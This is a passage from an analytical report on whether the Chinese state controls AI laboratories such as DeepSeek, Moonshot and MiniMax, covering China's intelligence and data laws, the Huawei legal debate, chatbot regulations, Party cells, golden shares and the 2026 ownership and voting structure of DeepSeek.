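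Lin Sinan (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出*, a report on Hangzhou's local news portal, places the meeting during DeepSeek's second funding round in July. Li and Wen date it to May, before the first round closed, as does the leaked document. The date matters because a founder takes a larger risk by telling his first outside investors that profits will have to wait if he doesn't yet have their money.

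People also adapt what they say to their audience. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research as part of the AI+ initiative because officials want to hear about applications. The same project can therefore be presented as AGI to investors and as industrial policy in a grant application. Remarks that the speaker meant to keep private deserve more weight, and Liang's seem to be among them. DeepSeek paused its second round after the leak, reportedly because he was displeased.

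Censorship affects some subjects more than others. H told Afra Wang that DeepSeek needs approval from the Party's propaganda department in Hangzhou for its external communications, but nobody else has confirmed this. Liu cut short a passage about communism in his post, remarking that it might not get past the censors. But the post was still up five days later, and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. Hangzhou's news portal printed Liang's statement about doing only AGI. Officials evidently tolerate talk of AGI, and Chan reasons that they would have discouraged it if they were hiding a programme. They are less likely to tolerate complaints about officials, so a founder who never mentions government pressure may have felt none or may be avoiding the subject.

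Translation also introduces errors. Liang avoided the ambiguity of 通用人工智能 in 2024 by using the English letters "AGI", and Wu explained what he meant, but officials seldom do either. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that software produced the leaked transcript from a recording, that an AI system tidied it, and that nobody separated the speakers, so an investor's remark could be mistaken for Liang's. The AI model Claude translated the English version published by Sinocism, a newsletter about China, and a human edited the translation.

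Even Chinese-language summaries can be inaccurate. Phoenix lists world models among the things Liang refuses to make. According to Huxiu's summary of the same meeting, DeepSeek will develop them as needed but does not treat them as its main focus.

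## What Chinese law and Party rules require of companies

Officials can hold a legal power over a company without using it, so the law alone can't show that every Chinese company is an arm of the Party, whatever its founder's aims. The most common argument for blanket state control draws that conclusion from the largely true premise that Chinese law obliges every company to help the authorities.

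### The National Intelligence Law

People who make the argument usually cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and revised in April 2018. It requires every organisation and every citizen to help with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. The surrounding articles also matter, and they appear below as worded before the revision, in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017).

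| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations |
| 10 | Agencies may use the necessary means at home and abroad |
| 11 | Agencies collect information on acts that involve foreigners and endanger China's security or interests |
| 14 | Agencies may require organisations and citizens to give necessary support |
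| 16 and 17 | Officers with the right papers may enter restricted places, question people and read files, and may requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings |
| 19 and 27 | Officers may not exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and anyone may report them if they do |
| 28 | Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime |

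The law doesn't define intelligence work or list the help that agencies can ask for. It also seems to have changed existing practice less than its critics suggest. Canada's intelligence service judged in *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* that the law codified existing practice while adding some significant new principles. If so, Chinese agencies were already getting help from companies before 2017 and would probably keep getting it if the legislature repealed Article 7.

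### Data and networks

Article 30 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support when those agencies are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crime. The term "network operator" covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services on one, including every company with a public chatbot. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the version in force since 1 January 2026. The law's penalties chapter sets no specific fine for refusing to give the support Article 30 requires, although it does set fines for installing malicious programs, which Article 24 forbids.

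The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, comes closest to setting a procedure for state access to data. In DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), Article 35 requires police and state security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" before they obtain data, and then requires the company to cooperate. When the draft appeared, DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* suggested that this could be a step towards limiting Article 14 of the intelligence law. However, the state itself grants the approval, under rules that the article leaves to other regulations, and the company has no part in the decision.

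A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $74,000). One that gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without permission can be fined 5 million yuan. Either sum would be trivial to Alibaba or ByteDance. If such companies comply, concern for their licences, staff and future dealings with officials is a more likely reason than the fine.

### The argument over Huawei

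Huawei prompted the fullest debate about these laws. In May 2018, as the United States considered restrictions on Huawei's equipment, the company submitted a legal opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers argued that no Chinese law explicitly lets the authorities make a company install a backdoor (a hidden route into its products). They also argued that the intelligence law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Zhong Lun later told the Financial Times that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and that such activities would breach the privacy principle in China's constitution.

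This is a reasonable reading of the text, since no article mentions backdoors and the ban on malicious programs suggests that the law does not require them. But the question is narrow. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger issue of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Other lawyers told the newspaper that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China, and Wang Congwei, at a Beijing firm, said it could not refuse. For an AI company, the data matter more than backdoors, since anyone who uses a chatbot through the developer's own app sends the developer their conversations.

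The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion, and Huawei also presented that review as independent legal advice. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found a disclaimer in the review saying it should not be treated as an opinion on the application of Chinese law, which undermines Huawei's use of it. Sinopsis also objected that Zhong Lun's managing partner held a Party post, but this is a weaker point because anyone can check the firm's reasoning against the statutes.

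Donald Clarke, a George Washington University professor who studies Chinese law, replied to Zhong Lun in March 2019. His post, reprinted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* (2019), acknowledged that another American specialist, Jacques deLisle, largely supported Huawei's position. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, Clarke's main objection was that Chinese courts are part of the state and do not check its power, so a company could not challenge an unlawful order before an independent judge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report to Congress, *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), makes the same argument about the whole legal system, in which the Party uses law "to wield power, not constrain it".

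Clarke's objection shows that Article 8 is not a reliable safeguard. People who are reassured by its promise to respect lawful interests are mirror-imaging, because they assume that a Chinese court would enforce the promise as an American or German court might. But the objection also weakens arguments that rely on Article 7. If law does not limit what the agencies can demand, they hardly need a statute to authorize their demands, and the statute's wording is a poor guide to what they do.

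Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, developed this point in 2024 in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. He doubts that the legislature meant Article 7 to make people gather or share information. He notes that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that the penalties apply only to obstruction. Help must also be "in accordance with law", which may include the law on personal information. Article 11, which comes closest to describing what the agencies are looking for, concerns foreign-linked threats to China's security.

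Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, had already pointed out a problem with this reading, which is that the law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to cooperate. An official could call a refusal obstruction, and by Clarke's argument no independent court would overrule him. Daum grants that nothing in the text prevents Chinese espionage and that a company would struggle to resist a direct request. His argument succeeds against the claim that one sentence in a 2017 statute turned every Chinese business into a spy, but it does not reassure people whose data a Chinese company holds, and he doesn't claim that it should.

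The Federal Communications Commission took the broad view in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), which barred carriers from spending a federal subsidy on Huawei equipment. The commission concluded that the law could reasonably permit Chinese agencies to compel even Huawei's American subsidiary to carry out their directives. It relied on the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling for the law's geographical reach. The firm had found that the law, read literally, had an "unusually broad scope of application", but warned that it was working from an English version and not interpreting the law within China's own legal system.

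The FCC said it would see a significant risk even if Huawei's narrower reading were right, because officials could also apply pressure outside the law, through subsidies, employee unions or threats. That was a reasonable basis for deciding what public money should be spent on. The FCC did not have to establish that Huawei had ever received an order, and it did not try to in this part of its reasoning.

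### Compulsory powers in other countries

Other states can also make companies hand over data and keep quiet about it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid warrant or order obtain data that an American company stores abroad. A separate foreign intelligence law lets them compel communications companies to help monitor foreigners overseas. A secret court approves the monitoring programme without ruling on each target. Hawes (2022), in *Huawei*, quotes a 2019 statement in which ministers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called on technology companies to design encrypted products so that governments with legal authority could obtain access.

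The main difference is how far a company can contest an order. Yahoo fought an American surveillance order in 2007 and 2008, and lost in the secret surveillance court. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to write software that would help the FBI open a dead gunman's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after a secret government order, which it challenged before a tribunal. No Chinese company is known to have beaten an intelligence agency in court or refused one in public.

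These protections do less for foreigners. An Indian who uses an American chatbot has few rights under American surveillance law, so the company's ability to go to court may matter little to them. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes governments that now want local companies to store their citizens' data on local servers, beyond foreign jurisdiction. Its cases include American measures against TikTok and a Chinese programme called "Delete America". Both governments evidently worry about what the other could compel companies to do, and neither needs to prove that the other has used that power.

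### Rules for public chatbots

Officials routinely and openly use one set of powers over AI companies. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model or uses one internally without offering it to that public.

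Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their services from generating content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the CAC. In practice this works as a licence, which Baidu was waiting for in the summer of 2023. Under Article 19, providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

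A technical document from February 2024 set out how to test a model before filing, and a national standard has since replaced it. The company needed a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set that it should answer, presumably so that a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused everything.

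The CAC had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024. They had different owners and purposes but went through the same process, which fits state constraint better than state direction. Officials restrict what a chatbot can say but let the company decide whether to sell it to schools or give it away. Officials also relaxed the rules before adopting them. A draft from April 2023 would have made providers guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, whereas the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data's truth and accuracy.

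Because the rules bind every public service in China, a model's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests is evidence that its maker complied with the rules, but not evidence of who decided the company's prices, choice of chips or release dates.

### Party cells

A Party cell is a Communist Party organisation inside a company, formed by employees who are Party members. Article 18 of the Company Law, in the version in force since July 2024, requires companies to have one in accordance with the Party's constitution and to provide the conditions for its activities. The Party's constitution requires a cell where there are at least three full members. The duty covers companies registered in China whoever owns them, so the Chinese subsidiaries of American firms have cells too, as Huawei pointed out to the FCC.

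Under Article 170 of the Company Law, the Party organisation in a state-funded company exercises leadership and discusses major business decisions. The law gives Party organisations in private companies no such role and no vote on the board. A golden share, a tiny state stake with special rights, can give officials a more direct say.

Estimates of how common Party cells are depend on which firms are counted. According to Party statistics, 73 per cent of private firms, or about 1.9 million, had cells in 2017. That implies a total of about 2.6 million firms, but China had more than 27 million registered private companies at the time. Most of the rest were probably too small to have three Party members. Hawes, a law academic in Sydney, found that the number of private firms with cells fell by about 400,000, or 21 per cent, between 2017 and 2019. Cells are standard at the big technology companies.

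Hawes argues that owners mostly use the cells for their own purposes. He cites the political scientist Bruce Dickson, who found that Party-building in private firms had done more for the firms than for Party leadership, and a 2017 study by Xiaojun Yan and Jie Huang, who concluded that most cells "just do what the business owners want". In a 2010 national survey, almost 70 per cent of entrepreneurs who were Party members were also the Party secretaries of their own firms. A 2016 dissertation found that most cells met only once every three to six months, and that 15 per cent of firms had no regular meetings. In another survey, only 0.4 per cent of entrepreneurs thought the cell was essential to their business.

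Huawei's Party branch is more active than most. According to Hawes, management uses it for motivational training, including "self-criticism" sessions in which divisions confess to faults in their products. Self-criticism was a practice in Mao's political campaigns, and Ren Zhengfei compared Huawei's version to "hitting employees a hundred times with a soft pillow".

The FCC was more concerned. It cited complaints from Western companies that Party committees had tried to "guide" their Chinese affiliates, and reasoned that a company headquartered in China would be more exposed to such pressure. That reasoning has merit. Google could close its Chinese search engine in 2010 when it no longer wanted to censor results, but Baidu, as a Chinese company, does not have that option.

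The studies Hawes cites are good evidence about routine business in normal times. They are less informative about what would happen if senior officials badly wanted something, because surveys of meetings and attitudes would not measure that. An owner who serves as Party secretary keeps a rival out of the post but also puts himself under Party discipline. Hawes's figures also predate September 2020, when the Party's leadership told officials to strengthen their political work among private entrepreneurs. If Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai are right that the Party's influence has grown, a cell that did little in 2016 may do more now.

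Even so, the existence of a Party cell, like High-Flyer's high-tech certificate, is weak evidence of state control, because a large firm would have one whether or not officials ran it. Minutes showing that a cell had overruled managers on a product would be much stronger evidence, and so would a Party secretary appointed from outside over the founder's objections.

### From a legal power to its use

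Article 7 binds every firm in China, so it applies to DeepSeek whether officials directed its decision to publish its models or Liang Wenfeng made the decision for his own reasons. Its likelihood ratio under the updating rule is therefore exactly one. The law can reasonably affect an analyst's starting odds, since state direction is more plausible where companies have no independent court to turn to. But it gives no reason to think state direction is more likely at DeepSeek than at MiniMax, or in one of DeepSeek's decisions than in another.

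Evidence of an actual demand has to come from other sources, and governments have investigated Huawei most closely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found serious defects in Huawei's products but did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. In 2019 American intelligence officials privately admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that they had no hard evidence for the most damning claims about state control of the company. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians had put malicious code into an Australian network in 2012. Its reporters found no sign that Huawei's leaders had known, and Australia's main operators denied it had happened.

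The British finding carries some weight because the inspectors examined the products, where deliberate tampering might have left traces. It is much less relevant to a chatbot. If a state security officer asked DeepSeek for a user's conversations, the request would leave no trace in the app or the model, and Article 7 would require the staff to keep it secret. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that officers have made no such requests.

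Some decisions can rest on the state's power to compel companies, even without a documented case of its use. A lawyer in Frankfurt considering pasting a client's files into DeepSeek's app needs to know that the company stores the data in China, that agencies there could demand it, and that she would probably never find out if they did. She doesn't need a documented case, and neither did the FCC. Even Hawes accepts that keeping Huawei out of 5G networks may be prudent. If the lawyer downloads the open weights and runs them on her own computers, the conversations need never reach the company, and this worry mostly disappears.

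The same facts do little to explain why DeepSeek published those weights, because officials could have ordered the company either to publish them or to keep the model secret.

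## Who owns, funds and votes in the main laboratories

Chinese law gives officials much the same powers over every company, but ownership varies. A state body with most of the votes in a laboratory could replace its managers without using the National Intelligence Law. Ownership records can therefore reveal differences between companies that statutes can't, but they go out of date quickly. According to DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026), DeepSeek increased its registered capital in April, July and November 2026, and each increase changed the owners' percentage stakes.

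### How to trace an owner

Most of the young Chinese laboratories began with the two-layer structure described in WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). The top layer is a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, where venture capital funds and founders hold their shares. It files nothing in China, and outsiders generally can't see who owns it until it lists on a stock exchange. The lower layer is a Chinese operating company that employs the staff, holds the licences and earns the revenue. It must list its direct shareholders in the public national company registry. Domestic investors, including government bodies, hold their shares in this company.

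Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, many Chinese internet groups link their Cayman company to their Chinese company only by contract. The Cayman company has a right to the Chinese company's profits but owns none of its shares, and the shareholders listed on the Chinese register may simply be holding the shares for the group. An accurate percentage from that register can therefore be of little use in working out who receives the profits.

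Chinese regulators have been pressing companies to give up their holding companies abroad. StepFun dismantled its two layers of holding companies in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same. This pressure is a form of state constraint, but it also makes Chinese company registers more informative about who owns the laboratories.

"Ownership" can mean a registered stake, an economic interest or voting power. A registered stake is the percentage beside a shareholder's name in the registry. An economic interest is the share of profits or sale proceeds that someone ultimately receives, whether or not the registry lists them. Voting power is the share of votes that someone controls at a shareholders' meeting.

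Look-through ownership measures the economic interest. To calculate it, multiply the percentages along the chain from the final owner to the company, and add the results if there are several chains. For example, the investment arm of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator, has 7.6522 per cent of a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, according to Yang Xiaoxiao (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. The partnership holds 17.2650 per cent of DeepSeek's operating company (Chuanguan News's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists all five direct shareholders). So

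0.076522 × 0.172650 = 0.0132,

and China Mobile's economic interest in DeepSeek is about 1.32 per cent. Its registered stake is zero, because only the partnership's name is on DeepSeek's register. Whether it has a vote depends on who runs the partnership.

Analysts can report very different figures for state ownership without making a mistake, depending on where they stop tracing the chain of shareholders. CITIC Securities, a listed brokerage, holds 1.32 per cent of Hangzhou Chengyan, the same share as China Mobile. The brokerage's largest shareholder is the state conglomerate CITIC, which holds about a fifth of it. An analyst who treats the brokerage as a state investor will add the full 1.32 per cent to the state's total, while one who multiplies that stake by CITIC's share of the brokerage will add about 0.26 per cent.

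### The five start-ups in August 2026

WireScreen traced the owners of the five young laboratories on 6 August 2026. It sells ownership data, so it benefits if readers believe that share registers hide a lot. But it labels which figures come from filings and which it calculated, and it warns that ownership is not the same as control.

| Company | Founders | Government bodies | Tencent and Alibaba |
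|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng has an 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, through a national AI fund | Tencent |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over eighteen bodies | Both |
| StepFun | No current figure | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; no percentages yet | Tencent |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie's vehicles hold 22.7% of the shares but control the company | No figure | Both; Alibaba has 12.6% |
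| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together control 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Both |

These percentages are for each laboratory's Chinese operating company, except for MiniMax, where they are for the whole group because its parent company is listed. Zhipu's figures come from the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. Tsinghua is a public university, so an analyst could reasonably put the state's share of Zhipu at 8.4 per cent.

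Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. But when WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships among them back to their investors, it found eighteen government bodies. The largest holder is the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages a national pension reserve, with 7.4 per cent. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 per cent, the central commission that oversees state-owned enterprises (SASAC) has 1.3 per cent, and the city of Yangzhou has 1 per cent. Most of the others have 0.6 per cent or less.

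State bodies have an 18.1 per cent economic interest in Moonshot, although the company looks entirely private on the register. That interest does not amount to control of nearly one-fifth of the company, because investors in a fund normally leave it to the fund's manager to vote the shares. The city of Yangzhou, for example, probably has no more say in Moonshot's next model than a member of a pension fund has in the companies the fund owns. Even if all eighteen bodies could vote together, Yang's registered stake would outvote them. The figure does show state support in the form of public money. Some of that money came through government guidance funds, which are investment funds set up with public money to steer capital towards favoured industries, and it can carry conditions.

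WireScreen separately attributes 4.5 per cent of Moonshot to state enterprises and 3.6 per cent to guidance funds, and leaves out a further 1.8 per cent held by state-linked insurers. It does not add these figures to the 18.1 per cent, presumably because that would count a city's money in a guidance fund twice. Adding them all, including the insurers' share, would give 28 per cent.

Nobody outside Moonshot seems to know how much of the whole group Alibaba owns. Published estimates range from the mid-teens to 36 per cent, and even the lowest would make Alibaba's stake matter more than Yangzhou's. If most of Alibaba's shares are in an overseas holding company, the Beijing register will not show them.

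At MiniMax, voting power differs greatly from share ownership. Hong Kong lets some founders hold shares with up to ten votes each, and at that maximum, 22.7 per cent of the shares would carry about 75 per cent of the votes. When the company listed in January 2026, Yan's vehicles had 72.1 per cent of the votes and somewhat more of the shares than they have now.

Tencent has invested in all five companies and Alibaba in three, although both develop competing models. A large company that isn't sure which laboratory will succeed has a reason to invest in each, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in American laboratories that compete with their own. Officials could also have asked Tencent to invest in all five, and the registers would look the same.

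### DeepSeek before it had investors

DeepSeek had no venture capital until 2026, though someone who pictured it as a Californian start-up would have expected some. High-Flyer, the hedge fund firm Liang co-founded, paid for the laboratory. In an April 2025 report, a select committee of the US House of Representatives put the initial funding at $420 million and noted that DeepSeek also had access to High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

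At that time Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership in which Liang had a majority, held 99 per cent of the company, and Liang himself held the other 1 per cent. In April 2026 the company raised its registered capital from 10 million yuan to 15 million, and his direct stake rose to 34 per cent. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* presents this as a way to secure control before taking on other investors.

That column also gives Liang a total economic interest of 84.29 per cent after the change, which looks like an old number. ITHome's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his total at 67.42 per cent in November, when he held 25.60 per cent directly and Ningbo Cheng'en held 49.70 per cent. These figures imply that he owns about 84.1 per cent of Ningbo Cheng'en, because

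25.60 + (0.841 × 49.70) ≈ 67.4.

If he owned the same share of the partnership earlier, his total before April was 1 + (0.841 × 99), or 84.3 per cent. After April it would have been nearly 90 per cent.

### The two funding rounds of 2026

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. People had speculated that the Big Fund, a state semiconductor fund, would lead the round, but Jiang reports that Liang led it with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. In July DeepSeek registered two new shareholders. Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership that held the commercial investors' money, had 8.52 per cent, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund had 0.28 per cent, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

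A larger round followed in October. The Information published its details in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi summarised them the same day.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Liang Wenfeng | About 20 billion | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
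| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion | About 1 billion |
| State investors' share of the round | 2% | 27% |
| Liang's economic interest afterwards | 81.6% | 67.4% |

Estimates of DeepSeek's valuation after the June round range from about 320 billion yuan to the 400 billion that Jiang's source gave. The register points to about 350 billion, since the national AI fund paid roughly 980 million yuan for 0.28 per cent. The reported valuation after the October round was 615.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) calls that round the largest venture financing ever raised by a Chinese AI company.

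DeepSeek has not confirmed any of the amounts, but some can be checked against the registration records. For example, if investors paid about 104.5 billion yuan into the new partnership, Tencent would have paid 10 billion for its 9.5653 per cent share, and China Mobile would have paid 8 billion. Both amounts fit the leaked figures.

The 27 per cent figure also holds up. China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, two vehicles of the investment bank CICC, a vehicle linked to the insurer China Life and another linked to the chipmaker SMIC all joined the partnership. Their investments and the national fund's direct purchase make up 27 per cent of the new capital. The Information apparently counted an investor as belonging to the state if the state controls it or has a large stake in it, and did not multiply the stakes along each ownership chain to calculate the final owners' shares.

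State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in one funding round, which bought about 17.4 per cent of DeepSeek. They therefore got 0.27 × 17.4, or 4.7 per cent, of the company, and the national fund's first purchase brings the total to about 5 per cent. The true figure could be slightly higher, because Securities Times' *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that several state-owned banks acquired an indirect stake in the first round through a national green development fund, but does not give the size of that stake.

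The jump from 2 to 27 per cent has a commercial explanation. DeepSeek doubled its target during the round, partly because the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen in China from about 15 million yuan to 19 million in four months. It also wanted reserves in case the AI boom collapsed. A company looking for 100 billion yuan in China will find much of it at state-owned institutions. But the state may also have wanted to support its most famous laboratory, and Yang writes that many investors cited support for Chinese models as one of their reasons. The percentage fits both explanations, so the terms on which the state investors invested are more useful evidence.

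### Who votes at DeepSeek

Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's June funding round, commercial investors put their money into an entity that Liang ran, gave up their voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years unless it went public sooner. The national AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly and was the only outside investor with voting rights.

Registration records from November largely settle who is in charge of Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership for the October round. It has 32 partners. One of them, the company Hangzhou Chengce, has put in 0.0001 per cent of the capital and runs the partnership. Liang owns 99 per cent of Hangzhou Chengce, which also runs the partnership from the first round, as Liu Xiaojie (2026) points out in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The other 31 partners, including China Mobile and China Telecom, are limited partners. Under China's Partnership Enterprise Law,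 limited partners may not manage a partnership's business or represent it to outsiders, so Liang's company casts the partnership's vote at DeepSeek's shareholders' meetings.

Zheng Haiyun (2026) writes in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that DeepSeek's second-round investors have no votes. The article cites no source for this, but it is what one would expect from the records and the law.

By default, shareholders in a Chinese limited company vote in proportion to their capital. The following result applies that rule to DeepSeek's register of 17 November.

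| Direct shareholder | Registered stake | Who casts the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7020% | Liang, according to the House committee |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6041% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (October investors) | 17.2650% | Liang's company |
| Hangzhou Chengli (June investors) | 7.0364% | Liang's company |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.3925% | The fund |

Liang thus controls 99.6 per cent of the votes, although his economic interest is 67.4 per cent. Without Ningbo Cheng'en, he would control 49.9 per cent. The House committee inferred that he controls Ningbo Cheng'en from his majority stake in it, but a majority stake doesn't guarantee control of a partnership, as Hangzhou Chengyan shows. Still, nobody appears to have suggested that anyone else runs Ningbo Cheng'en. The national fund's ordinary vote of 0.39 per cent is too small to block any decision, even one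 that needs a two-thirds majority, such as changing the company's articles.

How both sides behaved in the negotiations is better evidence of who controls DeepSeek than the percentages are. People close to the deal told Yang that investors who asked for better terms heard there was no room to negotiate, and that they received little information about the company. DeepSeek also vetted the investors behind the funds and turned down one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. At least one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. This is hard to reconcile with state direction, because officials running DeepSeek would have had little reason to set terms that some state institutions could not accept.

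Private agreements could still give state investors rights that don't appear in any register, such as a veto over a sale. ITHome's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reports that DeepSeek registered another change of investors and filed its articles on 24 November. It gives no details of either, but still puts Liang's interest at 67.42 per cent.

Officials can also influence DeepSeek through its planned stock market listing. The company has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and reportedly plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026. The stock exchange and the securities regulator will have to approve the listing. Until then, officials can delay a listing that Liang's investors want very much, which probably gives them more influence than the national fund's vote does.

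### The claims of 2025

Several American organisations had said that the Chinese state backed or controlled DeepSeek well before any state body owned part of it. Radio Free Asia inferred high-level government support from High-Flyer's high-tech certificate in January 2025. In March, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" in its proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan. The House committee's report followed in April. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, asserted in *DeepSeek Receives Millions in Funding, Support from CCP Entities* that the Party heavily supported and influenced the company through SASAC and several military and intelligence organisations.

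If "controlled" means owned, the register of early 2025 contradicts the claim. Liang's economic interest was about 84.3 per cent, which left at most 15.7 per cent for everyone else, and there is no sign that this remainder belonged to the state. In August 2026 WireScreen traced the same partnership to its owners and reported no state ownership at DeepSeek except the national fund's new 0.28 per cent. The House committee did not claim that the state owned DeepSeek. It concluded in its section on ownership that Liang had effective control, and then turned to other connections.

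| Connection | Who cited it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's high-tech certificate | Radio Free Asia | State support, through tax relief |
| DeepSeek's place in a subsidised innovation corridor in Hangzhou | House committee | State support at most, and open to the corridor's other companies |
| Research on drone swarms by an academic who taught Liang | House committee | The academic's interests |
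| Ties to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute | House committee | Business or research dealings; direction only if the institute gave orders |
| Code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked to China Mobile | House committee, citing the security firm Feroot | A risk to users' data |
| Influence through SASAC and military bodies | American Security Project | State direction, if anyone documented an instruction; not ownership |
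| The possibility that the Party could compel DeepSeek to act | OpenAI | A legal power over every Chinese company |

The China Mobile link deserved attention because the American government lists the operator as a Chinese military company. The committee's summary said that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through connected infrastructure, but the body of the report stated that the extent of any transmission through China Mobile was unconfirmed. Either way, nearly everyone in China with a telephone uses a state operator's network without taking the operator's orders, and a company can do the same.

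OpenAI was right that DeepSeek was subsidized, if tax relief counts as a subsidy. To support its claim of state control, OpenAI argued that DeepSeek resembled Huawei and that the Party could force the company to manipulate its models. The same argument would apply to MiniMax or Alibaba. OpenAI was also asking for restrictions on a competitor. The House committee quoted OpenAI at length on a separate accusation, that DeepSeek had copied the abilities of OpenAI's models, so the committee and OpenAI are not entirely independent sources.

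China Mobile invested in DeepSeek in October 2026, and state institutions now own about 5 per cent of the company. That investment came too late to have influenced the release of a model in January 2025, so it doesn't confirm what the 2025 reports claimed about that year, though it may make them seem right today.

### Golden shares

A golden share, typically a 1 per cent stake, can give a state body a board seat or a veto. Moonshot's public investors hold a far larger stake.

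ByteDance is the best-known example. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund backed by the internet regulator, the CAC, took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese operating company. It reportedly paid about 2 million yuan, when the group was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It gained the right to appoint one of the operating company's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation. Global investors hold their shares in ByteDance's Cayman parent, where the state-owned shareholder has no board seat. ByteDance says the arrangement concerns licences for its Chinese video and news services and has no effect on its business abroad.

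Alibaba's case is narrower. In January 2023 an investment vehicle of the same CAC-backed fund took a 1 per cent stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou, and a person with the same name as a CAC official joined its board. The subsidiary belonged to Alibaba's digital media business, which includes a web browser and a video site, while the Qwen models come from the cloud business.

In both cases the regulator bought a stake in the part of the group that publishes news and video, which suggests that its main concern was content. A golden share is stronger evidence of state influence than the mere existence of a Party cell, because a director can see plans before the public does and object to a product. But one director out of three can still be outvoted, unless the company's articles provide a veto. A board seat at a browser company is also an unlikely way to control how Alibaba prices a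 language model.

The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek looks a little like a golden share, because it is tiny and carries a vote that bigger investors lack. But the fund invested at almost exactly the same valuation as commercial investors, whereas ByteDance's state shareholder paid next to nothing for its board seat. The fund paid 980 million yuan for 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek in June, and the commercial investors paid roughly 30 billion yuan for 8.52 per cent. Both purchases valued the company at about 350 billion yuan.

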